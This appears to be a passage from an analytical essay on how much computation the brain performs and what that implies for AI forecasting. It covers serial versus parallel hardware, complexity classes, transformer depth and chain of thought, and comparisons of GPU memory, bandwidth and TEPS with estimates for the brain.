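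**The computing required to do the tasks in a brain-like way** depends directly on how the brain works, but also on how closely a program must resemble it. Suppose a program splits its work between two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, but within each half uses the most efficient methods possible, however unlike the brain's. If that is brain-like enough, the question is nearly the same as asking for M. If it isn't, one must specify how much more resemblance is needed, and each answer gives a different number. Carlsmith's median of about 10^15 FLOP/s is for one particular kind of brain-like model.

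**The computing required by a system that people could find.** This meaning includes only systems that some process of training and engineering could produce, because engineers can't use a very efficient program that they have no way to discover. The number therefore depends on whose methods are considered, and at what date. It corresponds to R, the quantity that a forecaster needs.

One could ask how many FLOP/s the brain performs, just as a manufacturer can say how many a chip performs. Carlsmith thinks this question either turns into one of the other questions or raises new ones.

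Christiano suggested testing any definition of the brain's computing power by applying it to a computer. A good definition should give about 10^14 FLOP/s for a V100 chip, because that is what the chip performs. Definitions that require a model to closely resemble the original's inner workings tend to fail this test. For example, simulating every transistor in a V100 takes vastly more computing power than the chip delivers.

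It isn't clear which meaning Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind, though Carlsmith finds some support for the first in Moravec's writing. The meaning determines whether the two objections to the brain benchmark apply. Yudkowsky's character claims that a well-designed machine could do the same work with fewer operations, which is a claim about M. If "equivalent" means the computing needed to work the way a brain does, then the estimate includes any waste in the brain's design, and a more efficient machine wouldn't change it.

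## Whether slow neurons working in parallel inflate the count of operations

Yudkowsky's argument from parallelism starts from the fact that fast serial hardware can do the work of slow parallel hardware without extra operations, while the reverse is often not true. He guesses that general intelligence includes so much work unsuited to slow parallel hardware that the brain uses many more operations than a better machine would need. Computer science can examine the first claim exactly, but the guess depends on how much of the brain's work consists of long chains of steps, and the evidence on that is indirect.

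### Work, depth and running time

Let W be the total work of a computation and D its serial depth, both counted in operations, and suppose that p processors each do one operation per step. The job can't finish in fewer than D steps, because the operations in the longest chain have to wait for one another. It can't finish in fewer than W/p steps either, because p processors do at most p operations per step. In 1974 the mathematician Richard Brent showed that a sensible schedule comes close to these limits:

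number of steps ≤ W/p + D

To see why, sort the operations into D layers, so that each operation depends only on results from earlier layers. The p processors can then do the operations within a layer in any order. A layer of w operations takes w/p steps, rounded up to a whole number, so rounding adds at most one step per layer and at most D steps in all. For example, adding 1,024 numbers with 32 adders takes 36 steps. Brent's upper bound is about 42, and no schedule could take fewer than 32.

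Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made a related argument in 1967. Let f be the share of a job's running time that parallel hardware can speed up, and suppose that p processors divide that share perfectly. The job then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/p)

If 95% of a job can be done in parallel, a thousand processors make it 19.6 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster, because the other 5% takes as long as before.

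Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger jobs, and that the parallel part often grows while the serial part doesn't. Vision is probably like this. An eye with twice as many receptors gives the brain twice as many patches of the scene to analyse, but analysing each patch needn't take more steps in sequence.

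### Why conversion is cheap in only one direction

A fast processor can imitate many slow units by doing one unit's operation, saving the result and moving on to the next. The total number of operations is the same, though the processor needs enough memory and bandwidth to keep track of every unit.

The reverse fails when operations depend on one another. A brain-like machine with 10^13 units that each take 100 steps a second would have a capacity of 10^15 operations a second, a million times that of a serial machine with a single unit that takes 10^9 steps a second. The table shows how long each would take on a deep, narrow task (W = 10^9, D = 10^6) and on a shallow, wide one (W = 10^13, D = 10). It also includes a mixed machine, which has the same capacity as the brain-like machine but fewer, faster units.

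| Machine | Operations per second | Deep, narrow task | Shallow, wide task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like: 10^13 units, 100 steps a second | 10^15 | at least 10,000 seconds | about 0.1 seconds |
| Serial: 1 unit, 10^9 steps a second | 10^9 | 1 second | 10,000 seconds |
| Mixed: 10^6 units, 10^9 steps a second | 10^15 | about 0.001 seconds | about 0.01 seconds |

On the deep task, the brain-like machine takes 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours, to run the chain of a million steps at 100 steps a second, however many units it has. The serial machine takes one second. On the wide task, the serial machine is slower because it has to do ten trillion operations one at a time. The mixed machine beats the brain-like one on both tasks. At equal capacity, faster units can never do worse than slower ones, since they can simulate them. The chips that run today's AI models are mixed machines of this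 kind.

The deep task shows how a brain-based estimate could go wrong. In 10,000 seconds the brain-like machine could have performed 10^19 operations, but the task required only 10^9. On average, only a thousand of the machine's ten trillion units were active at each step. Someone who judged the task's difficulty by the machine's capacity would overestimate it by a factor of ten billion.

But counting the operations that the units actually performed would give 10^9, which is correct. Slowness makes a computation take longer without adding operations to it. The argument from parallelism therefore works against a count of actual activity only if slow hardware also leads its designer, or natural selection, to methods that require more operations.

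Slow neurons working in parallel can inflate the count of operations when time is short. Suppose each entry in a table of a million gives the location of another entry, and an animal needs to find the entry 1,024 links from a given starting point. Following the links one by one takes 1,024 lookups, or about ten seconds at 100 steps a second, which may be too long if a predator is near. With a million units, the animal could instead work out where two links lead from every entry at once, then use those results to find where four links lead, then eight, and so on. This takes ten rounds, or a tenth of a second, but it uses ten million lookups, about 10,000 times as many as following the chain. Any count of the units' activity would include all of them. A fast serial machine could follow the chain in about a microsecond, so it would not need the extra lookups.

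If the table never changed, the animal could store where 1,024 links lead from each entry and then answer each later question with a single lookup. A slow machine can therefore make up for its slowness with memory as well as with extra operations, provided the same questions keep coming up.

### What computer scientists have proved about serial problems

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character Eliezer calls the asymmetry between serial and parallel hardware "an obvious truth of computer science". The asymmetry is obvious for a particular method with a particular chain of steps, but it is harder to tell whether a problem has any quick parallel method at all.

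In complexity theory, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a serial computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NC contains the problems that a parallel computer can solve much faster, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size. The number of processors may grow as a fixed power of the size itself. For an input of a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so a problem in NC might take 20 steps, or 400 (20 squared).

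A problem in P is P-complete if a quick parallel method for it would yield one for every other problem in P. The standard example is working out the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. The obvious method is to go through the circuit gate by gate, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every circuit. Most theorists believe that P-complete problems have no quick parallel method, but this depends on the unproved assumption that NC and P differ.

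Results of this kind are hard to prove because they cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes this difficulty for the better-known question of whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A proof that they differ would have to rule out every efficient algorithm for some problem in NP. Those algorithms include neural networks with every possible set of weights, and Fortnow notes that we don't really know why neural networks are so powerful.

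Trusted assumptions about how hard problems are also sometimes turn out to be false. Many results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be made true grows exponentially with its number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) says the refutation lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%.

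The refutation makes no difference to any real computer. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the better of the new algorithm's two versions still tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The same caution applies to P-completeness, which concerns how the number of steps grows as inputs get larger without limit, whereas a brain has a fixed size. A P-complete problem might also allow a large parallel speed-up without being in NC. For example, if the number of steps grew as the square root of the input's size, so that a million items took a thousand steps, the problem would count as resistant to parallel speed-up in theory but would suit a brain fairly well. P-completeness supports the claim that some tasks suit serial hardware better, but it doesn't show whether the tasks that make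 up human intelligence are among them.

### How many steps the brain takes in a row

The 100-step rule, which Eliezer cites, comes from the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) gives the arithmetic behind it. People take about half a second to name a picture or to decide whether a sound is an English noun. Neurons need a few milliseconds for each basic operation, so the brain must do these tasks in about a hundred steps. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps and were much less general.

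Feldman and colleagues concluded that the brain must use a different kind of method, and they built small networks to show how it might work. One models the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can appear to face either of two ways. When a viewer's impression flips, the apparent position of every corner changes at once. In the model, units that stand for compatible judgments excite one another and units that stand for incompatible ones inhibit one another, so the network quickly settles into one reading. A similar network resolves ambiguous words. In "Bob threw a ball", the units for a sphere and for the act of propelling it excite each other. If the sentence continues "for charity", those words strengthen the unit for a dance, and the sphere reading loses support.

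These models are shallow and wide. Many small pieces of evidence each affect how the others are interpreted, and the network processes them all in a few rounds. If perception and language understanding mostly work this way, they resemble the wide task in the table, which suits slow parallel hardware.

However, the brain can't add units without limit to reduce its number of steps. Feldman and colleagues point out that about a million cells carry signals out of the retina, so a method of seeing that needed a unit for every pair of them would require about a million squared, or 10^12, units. The brain has only about 10^11 neurons, so it couldn't have a separate one for every line that joins two points on the retina. This rules out the ways of saving time that use the most neurons, at least if each combination needs its own neuron.

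In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues timed an even faster judgment. They showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained an animal. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, electrical recordings from the scalp began to differ between photographs with animals and those without. At three to five milliseconds per step, the brain had told the two kinds apart in 30 to 50 steps.

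Such experiments show that the brain recognises things by a shallow method, but not that this method needs the fewest operations. A deeper method might need far fewer, but the brain could not have evolved to use it if it took 10,000 steps in a row, because at 100 steps a second it would take more than a minute and a half to recognise a tiger.

The limit of 100 steps also applies only to tasks that take about a second or less. A person who thinks about a problem for an hour has time for about 360,000 steps, which a processor running at 10^9 steps a second could match in less than half a millisecond. Deliberate thought seems to use these steps. Calvin (1987) observed in *The brain as a Darwin Machine* that "the most distinctively human higher brain functions are surprisingly serial". He found this ironic because computer designers had just begun to build large parallel machines in the hope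 of simulating the brain's parallelism.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed information rates in typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people typically work at about 10 bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, it depends on how fast the characters come and how hard each one is to predict. English text is predictable enough that a character carries only about one bit, so a fast typist who produces ten characters a second transmits about ten bits.

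Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 10^9 bits a second in total, a hundred million times the rate of behaviour. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they attribute the low rate of output to a slow serial stage that they call the inner brain.

The figure of 10 bits a second is contested. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports about 39 bits a second for speech across 17 languages, and 28 to 45 for reading. The method of counting also leaves out much of what the brain controls. In typing, for example, it ignores how hard a finger presses a key, because that doesn't change the text. Someone interested in balance or posture would count such adjustments and get a higher rate.

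The more serious problem for the argument from parallelism is that bits of output don't measure computation. A chess player who chooses among 32 legal moves produces five bits, whether the choice comes from habit or from an hour of analysis. A slow serial stage could therefore involve so little computing per step that a fast processor could easily take it over. Or each step could use much of the cortex at once, as when the player recognises a familiar pattern in the position and then decides which move to examine next. Such thought would take many serial steps, each with a lot of parallel computation, and faster hardware would speed it up without reducing the number of operations.

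### Parallelism as a substitute for lookups

The slow spreadsheet computer in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* needs its many cores for "cache lookups". A cache keeps data or results close at hand so that a machine doesn't have to fetch or calculate them again. Elsewhere Yudkowsky has said he suspects that most of the brain's parallelism serves this purpose, and that a well-designed computer cluster of moderate size could think at a high level, and much faster than a person, with less total computing power.

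People rely heavily on stored answers. Most adults remember that seven eights are 56 instead of adding up eights. A machine that can take only 100 steps in half a second has little time to derive answers, so it makes sense for it to remember many of them.

Parallel hardware can use many more operations than necessary to look something up. Suppose the brain finds one item among a billion in memory by comparing a cue with all of them at once, which takes a billion comparisons. A serial computer that keeps the items in sorted order can find it in about 30, because each comparison halves the number of items left. If most of the brain's activity consisted of comparisons like these, its count of operations would overstate the number a serial computer needs by a factor of tens of millions.

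But people often recall things from inexact cues. They recognise a friend who has grown a beard, and a face seen from a new angle can't be looked up in a sorted list. Programs can group similar items in advance and search only the most promising groups, which avoids most of the comparisons but sometimes misses the best match. Theorists had argued that no method could solve some exact versions of this problem much faster than comparing everything with everything. Their proofs assumed a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Szeider notes that lower bounds that depend on either form lose their premise if the refutation holds. So there is no general proof that memory search needs all the parallel work, though the new algorithm doesn't provide a practical way to avoid it.

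Perception may need the parallel work too. Before the brain can look anything up, it has to turn the light on a million patches of retina into a description of what is there, and fast serial hardware would also have to process all of those patches. A strict lower limit on this work is hard to establish, because we can be certain only that a program must read whatever parts of the input could change its answer. One operation for each of Zheng and Meister's 10^9 bits a second would be a millionth of Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. How much more computing vision requires is an empirical question.

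The spreadsheet comparison also exaggerates the problem for estimates like Carlsmith's. Because he uses average firing rates, his count already leaves out idle capacity. Counting 200 steps a second for every synapse would have raised it by a factor of 200 to 2,000. The Moravec of the dialogue replies similarly, agreeing that neurons are slow and saying this is one reason his figure of 10^13 is more sensible than one that assumes every synapse operates at the maximum firing rate.

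Moravec's method avoids the objection more completely. His figure for the retina came from robot vision programs that ran on ordinary computers. The programmers could use any shortcut that fast serial steps allowed in detecting edges and movement, so the figure should already include those savings. His estimate for the whole brain may still be wrong, because it assumes that the rest of the brain needs as much computing for its size as the retina does. If other regions spend most of their activity on lookups that a serial machine could do in few operations, scaling up from the retina would overestimate the computing they need.

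Moravec's result is also within the range that Carlsmith got by counting spikes. If slow hardware had forced the visual system to do millions of times more work than necessary, we would expect estimates based on programs to fall far below estimates based on synapses, but they don't. This is weak evidence, since both methods are uncertain by large factors, and it concerns perception, where the case for parallel hardware is strongest. No comparable check exists for planning or reasoning.

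### Noisy parts and exact parts

Eliezer also argues that precise components can imitate noisy ones more easily than the reverse. The resources neurons need to be precise depend on how they represent a number. One way, which Luo describes in Nautilus, is to average many neurons that carry the same quantity. If the noise in each neuron is independent, the error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons.

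Reaching high precision by averaging takes many neurons. A 16-bit number distinguishes 65,536 values, so neurons accurate to one part in 100 would have to reduce their error about 655-fold. That takes 655 squared, or about 430,000 neurons, to represent one number. If the neurons share some of their noise, as neighbours often do, averaging may never reach that precision.

Neurons could represent the number much more efficiently with a digital code, in which a separate group stands for each of the 16 binary digits. Each group would only have to distinguish a zero from a one, which noisy neurons can do reliably with modest redundancy.

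A computer can imitate a noisy neuron by adding a random number to an exact result, but it usually doesn't need to, because the noise isn't useful. If the brain uses 100 neurons to carry a value that one exact component could hold, a count of spikes at synapses includes 100 noisy copies of the signal where a program needs one. If the whole brain were organised this way, the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would fall to 10^13.

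Nobody knows how much of the brain is redundant in this way. Neurons that respond to the same thing often also respond to other things, so a group that looks like 100 copies of one signal may carry several signals at once. Precision is also useful only if the task requires it. Artificial neural networks work well with low-precision numbers because each unit adds up many inputs and small errors tend to cancel. If the brain's methods are equally tolerant, it doesn't need to average the signals of most of its neurons, so exact hardware would save fewer operations. Each operation can use fewer bits, which reduces the circuitry it needs on a chip but doesn't change the number of operations.

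### How far the total could fall

Serial speed and exact arithmetic save operations on some of the things people do. Eliezer mentions adding 16,986 and 11,398 in one's head. If that takes five seconds, a brain that performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s uses 5 × 10^15 operations, though much of that activity goes to breathing, seeing and whatever else the brain is doing. A computer needs one addition, so for sums M is enormously smaller than F. The fourth premise of the argument is that general intelligence includes tasks that take far more operations on slow parallel hardware. Since general intelligence includes the ability to do sums, the premise is true as stated.

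The conclusion is about everything a brain does, so the size of the saving depends on how the brain's operations are divided between tasks. Amdahl's reasoning applies to operations as well as to time. If a better machine could avoid 90% of the brain's operations without adding any others, the remaining 10% would still have to be done, and the total would fall by a factor of ten. A hundredfold reduction requires avoiding 99% of the operations, and a thousandfold reduction requires avoiding 99.9%.

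If the visual cortex's share of the brain's operations is about the same as its share of the neurons, 1 to 10%, and seeing needs all of that parallel work, then improvements elsewhere could reduce the total by a factor of at most 10 to 100. Hearing, touch and the control of movement would lower that limit further if their operations are equally hard to reduce. The limit would no longer apply if there is an undiscovered serial method for vision that needs far fewer operations.

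Eliezer therefore has good reason to say that a skilled builder with fast hardware would need no more operations than the brain uses, and on some tasks far fewer. His confidence that general intelligence as a whole would need fewer operations also seems reasonable, because it would be a strange coincidence if none of the brain's work were a response to its slow parts. But that claim would be true whether the reduction was 10% or 99.9%. The asymmetry between serial and parallel hardware is equally consistent with both figures, so a forecaster who used it to lower the brain estimate by a factor of a thousand would be guessing.

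## How far today's AI hardware and models use serial speed

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that do enormous numbers of simple operations at once, even though engineers have had processors millions of times faster than a neuron for decades. If fast serial steps were an easy route to intelligence, one might expect the best AI to consist of long serial programs, like the AI programs of the 1980s that Feldman and colleagues compared with the brain. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Anthropic runs its model Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, and each of those chips is itself a parallel machine.

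### Why AI runs on parallel chips

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer of the network computes each number in its output by multiplying every number in its input by a weight and adding up the products. With 10,000 numbers in and 10,000 out, that makes 100 million multiplications, none of which depends on another. Adding up each set of 10,000 products in pairs takes 14 rounds. The layer needs about 200 million operations in total, but the longest chain that must run one after another is 15 operations.

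Graphics processors, or GPUs, suit such work because their makers designed them to calculate many pixels at once. The V100 chip does about 100,000 operations per clock tick. A later chip from the same maker, the H100, does about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or around a million per tick. Its clock is only slightly faster, so most of the improvement came from using shorter numbers and doing more operations at once.

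Clock rates stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, when faster clocks began to produce more heat than chips could shed. Peake cites a 2018 lecture by the computer designers John Hennessy and David Patterson on how fast a processor runs a single chain of instructions. That speed grew by 52% a year in the 1980s, doubling about every 20 months, but by 2018 it was growing by 3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes 23 years. Chipmakers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they added arithmetic units. Google's first chip for neural networks did 29 times as much neural-network computation per second as an ordinary processor.

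The success of parallel AI may show that much of what people mean by intelligence takes many computations at once but few steps in sequence, in which case the brain's parallelism does more than compensate for slow neurons. But engineers had a strong reason to choose parallel methods whatever intelligence requires. From about 2005, each new generation of chips sped up parallel programs a lot and serial programs only a little, so anyone working on a serial method for vision or language was at a growing disadvantage. The success of parallel AI is therefore better evidence about R, the computing that engineers need given what they know, than about M, the least that any program would need.

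GPUs combine parallel and serial computation, so the simple contrast between a parallel brain and a serial computer doesn't apply to them. How much AI gains from a GPU's fast units depends on how many steps AI models take in sequence.

### The fixed depth of a transformer

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Within each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from other tokens, and another step transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one.

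Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network, so a hard question gets no more layers per token than an easy one. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 126. Companies generally don't publish the number for their strongest current models, but 100 is a reasonable round figure. By coincidence, 100 is also the most steps that Feldman and colleagues thought the brain could take to recognise a picture.

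Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that such a network can solve only problems in a class called TC^0 in one pass. A problem is in TC^0 if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it however long the input is, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits may use gates that turn on when most of their inputs are on. With those gates, a few layers can add or multiply a whole list of numbers. A few layers of gates can therefore reproduce one layer of a transformer, and a fixed number of transformer layers needs only a fixed number of gate layers.

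Merrill and Sabharwal's proof covers transformers whose internal numbers have a length proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC^0*, extended the result to far higher precision than any practical computer uses.

TC^0 lies inside NC, the class of problems with quick parallel methods. If some problems in P have no quick parallel method, as most theorists believe, then no transformer can solve a P-complete problem in one pass for inputs of every length. Neither this result nor P-completeness sets a limit at any particular length, so a network with 100 layers might fail only on inputs longer than anyone gives it.

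Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design suited to training on a massive scale will have similar limits. An older design, the recurrent network, reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary, so its serial depth grows with the length of the text. But training it on a passage of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 sequential steps, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a known text at once. AI developers gave up the recurrent network's serial depth for the transformer's parallelism, and they gained a great deal because their chips do a million operations per tick.

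### Writing out intermediate steps

A transformer gains depth when it writes, because each new token is added to the text and then passes through all the layers. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, known as chain of thought, can build a chain of 100,000 layers. However, results from the upper layers can return to the bottom only through the choice of token, which carries at most 17 bits when there are 100,000 possible tokens.

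*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that chain of thought can, in principle, take transformers beyond TC^0. For example, a model can solve the standard P-complete problem, working out the output of a circuit of logic gates, by writing the output of one gate per token and using attention to find the earlier outputs that each gate depends on. A fixed number of layers is enough for each gate, and the text can be as long as the circuit requires.

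In the earlier example of following 1,024 links through a table, a transformer in which every token can draw on every other could use the doubling method. Each layer would double the number of links followed from every entry, so ten layers would be enough, but each layer would have to process the whole table. A model that writes out its steps would follow one link at a time and need at least 1,024 tokens.

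A model that uses 100 billion weights per token does about 200 billion operations to produce each one, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. If it adds two five-digit numbers by writing out ten tokens, it does two trillion operations for a sum that a processor can do in one. Its operation count therefore overstates the computation the task requires, as the brain's does for mental arithmetic. Models that work as coding agents often avoid this by writing an ordinary program and running it, as a person might use a calculator. This fits the claim by Yudkowsky's character that some tasks take far less computation on serial hardware, but the models still do most of their computation in the network.

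### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that many of the problems AI developers care about are inherently serial, meaning they lie outside NC. According to their Serial Scaling Hypothesis, progress on these problems requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. In their Sudoku example, extra solvers speed up work on a stack of easy puzzles, but not on a single hard puzzle in which each blank depends on others.

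Part of their case is mathematical. In a system called Rule 110, each cell in a row is on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Eight cases define the rule, yet it can imitate any computer program, and predicting a cell many steps ahead is P-complete, and so thought to be inherently serial. Colliding balls can also imitate a computer, so predicting their exact paths is serial in the same sense. But a model that keeps track of the balls can update their positions at each step with little computation. It needs a long chain of steps only if it loses track, perhaps because a ball went out of view, and has to replay everything since.

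The experiments that Liu and colleagues collect are more useful for judging the brain benchmark, because some of them compare depth with width. Aggarwal and Welleck found that models did better on maths problems when they spent a fixed number of tokens on one long chain of reasoning than when they split the same number among several shorter chains and took a majority vote. Kevin Wang and colleagues trained networks to control simulated bodies. For a humanoid body, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat one with 4 layers of 4,096 units. The deeper network needed only about a hundredth as many multiplications, because the number in each layer grows with the square of its width. These results fit the argument from parallelism, which predicts that taking more steps in sequence can give better results for the same work or less.

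It remains unclear how large the saving is for intelligence in general. Eight layers is well within the brain's hundred steps, so the humanoid result gives no reason to think the brain is too shallow to control a body efficiently. A majority vote is a crude way to use parallel computing, because the separate attempts share nothing until the end. Liu and colleagues also cite a program that plays the board game Hex better when it searches more positions, but a longer search adds computation as well as depth. They class grade-school maths questions as serial too, but those typically take two to eight steps, so a 100-layer network should have enough depth to solve them without writing anything down.

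Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis concerns problems in general. A parallel method may solve most cases in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. For example, an animal can avoid a falling rock without working out the rock's exact path.

Taking many steps in sequence doesn't guarantee much serial computation either. Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, start from random noise and clean it up over many passes through a network. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a diffusion model with a fixed-depth network can solve only problems in TC^0, even with unlimited passes. The passes converge quickly on the final result, so later ones contribute little. In one experiment they cite, a diffusion model for text did about as well with 32 passes as with 1,024.

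### Steps per second in models and in the brain

A language model's serial speed is roughly the number of layers per token multiplied by the number of tokens it writes per second. The token rate depends heavily on how many people share the hardware. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results from November 2026 for NVIDIA's 72-chip Vera Rubin system at two levels of use. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* gives the speed of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with a single user. The fastest figure is for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) recommends for simple code edits.

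| System | Tokens per second for each user | Layers per second, at 100 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin, 1,536 requests at once | 31.9 | about 3,200 |
| Vera Rubin, 5 requests at once | 160.9 | about 16,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300 hardware, 1 request | 216 | about 22,000 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | over 100,000 |

If the brain takes 100 steps a second, these systems are about 30 to 1,000 times as fast. A model writing 200 tokens a second passes through as many layers in 18 seconds as the brain takes steps in an hour. The comparison is loose, because a layer does more than one neuron does in one step. Each layer also contains perhaps ten operations that must run one after another, and counting those instead of layers would multiply the model's advantage by ten.

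Even so, the models use very little of their chips' serial speed. A chip that runs at 10^9 clock ticks a second and processes 20,000 layers a second spends 50,000 ticks on each layer. The longest chain of arithmetic in a layer is probably one or two hundred operations. The chip spends most of the remaining time moving data and doing calculations one after another that a larger machine could do at the same time.

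### Waiting for memory

To produce one token, a chip has to read every weight the model uses for that token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes a second, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*. If a model's weights take up one byte each and nearly fill the memory, reading them all takes about 24 milliseconds. The arithmetic for the token, about 1.6 × 10^11 operations, would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's full speed. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time, and the model can write only about 42 tokens a second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says that memory bandwidth often limits how fast AI models run more than arithmetic does.

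Spreading the weights over several chips speeds up generation, because the chips can read their shares at the same time. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second for a server with eight B200 chips. That would allow the same model up to 800 tokens a second, ignoring any delay in passing results between chips.

The cheaper remedy is to serve many people at once, since the chip can read a weight once and use it for every request. When the Vera Rubin system went from handling 5 requests at once to 1,536, its total output rose from 804 to 48,929 tokens a second, while each user's speed fell to a fifth. Much of the parallelism in an AI data centre consists of separate conversations, so its total FLOP/s is a poor measure of how fast it can work through any one of them.

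Lack of memory can also add operations. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the companies WEKA and Nebius ran a model on eight chips for eight hours, using hundreds of recorded coding sessions. When the system had only the chips' own memory, 60% of its work reading text went to text it had already processed. With a shared store for earlier results, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens. Counting the operations performed without that store would have greatly overstated how many the job required.

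Each synapse in the brain both stores a weight and applies it when a spike arrives, so the brain doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory and has as many places to read from as it has synapses. Carlsmith estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second. At one byte per weight, that would correspond to reading 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second, and even the low end is more than one H100 can read.

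### Counting signals instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares brains and computers by how fast they pass signals around. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. The benchmark gives a computer a large random network of points joined by links, called edges, and measures how fast it can work outwards from one point through the links. This takes little arithmetic, so the result depends mostly on how fast the machine can reach scattered places in memory and send messages between processors.

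A brain can't run the benchmark, but its neurons and synapses can be treated as the points and links of a graph. AI Impacts multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and got 18 to 640 trillion traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best supercomputer at the time reached 23 trillion. NVIDIA has since reported 410 trillion from a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips, towards the upper end of the estimated range for a single brain. At 2 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, the cluster's arithmetic capacity is about 16,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

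The number of H100 chips needed to match one brain therefore depends heavily on what one counts. The table uses Carlsmith's ranges for arithmetic and synapses, one byte per weight, and one chip's share of NVIDIA's record.

| Measure | One brain | One H100 | H100s per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^15 | 0.005 to 50 |
| Reading weights | 10^13 to 10^15 bytes a second | 3.35 × 10^12 | 3 to 300 |
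| Traversing links | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS | 5 × 10^10 | 360 to 13,000 |
| Storing weights | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 8 × 10^10 | 1,250 to 12,500 |

AI Impacts' estimate and the mechanistic method both multiply the brain's synapses by their firing rate, with the mechanistic method counting one FLOP per spike. The brain side of the estimate is therefore not independent of estimates of the brain's computation, although AI Impacts describes the estimate as relatively independent of them. The two methods differ in how they measure the machine. A GPU does arithmetic on ordered numbers very fast but follows scattered links much more slowly, so the same number of events takes up much less of its capacity by one measure than by the other.

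The comparison may also be unfair to the machine. A random network is an especially hard case, and AI Impacts points out that signals would be easier to handle if most of the brain's connections were short. More importantly, the last three rows show what it would take to copy the brain's weights and wiring, which a program that does the same tasks might not need. Language models use matrix multiplication, which reads weights in order. GLM 5.3, a model on which SemiAnalysis tests hardware, has 744 billion weights, less than 1% of the lowest estimate of the brain's synapses. This suggests that a full copy is a poor guide to the minimum, though it doesn't prove that a small fraction of the brain's storage is enough, because the model can't do everything a person can.

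### Chips with the same FLOP/s can do different amounts of work

FLOP/s is an unreliable guide even to how well a chip runs current models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) describes the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026 and which takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this index, NVIDIA's GB300 does about 25 times as much work as an H100 when running AI agents, though it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s. Connections between chips account for some of the difference. The GB300 does 1.9 times as much work per chip as the B300, which uses the same generation of silicon but works in groups of eight chips instead of 72.

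In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with data on chip sales and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An AI forecast that compared the brain's FLOP/s with the growth of hardware would have missed much of the increase in capacity.

The index can't simply replace FLOP/s in the brain comparison, because it measures chips on particular kinds of work. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that AI agents vary widely in how much arithmetic they need for each unit of memory and bandwidth. A program that worked like a brain would need these resources in its own proportions, perhaps little arithmetic and a lot of memory. The number of chips it needed would depend on which resource ran out first.

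### Chips laid out like a brain

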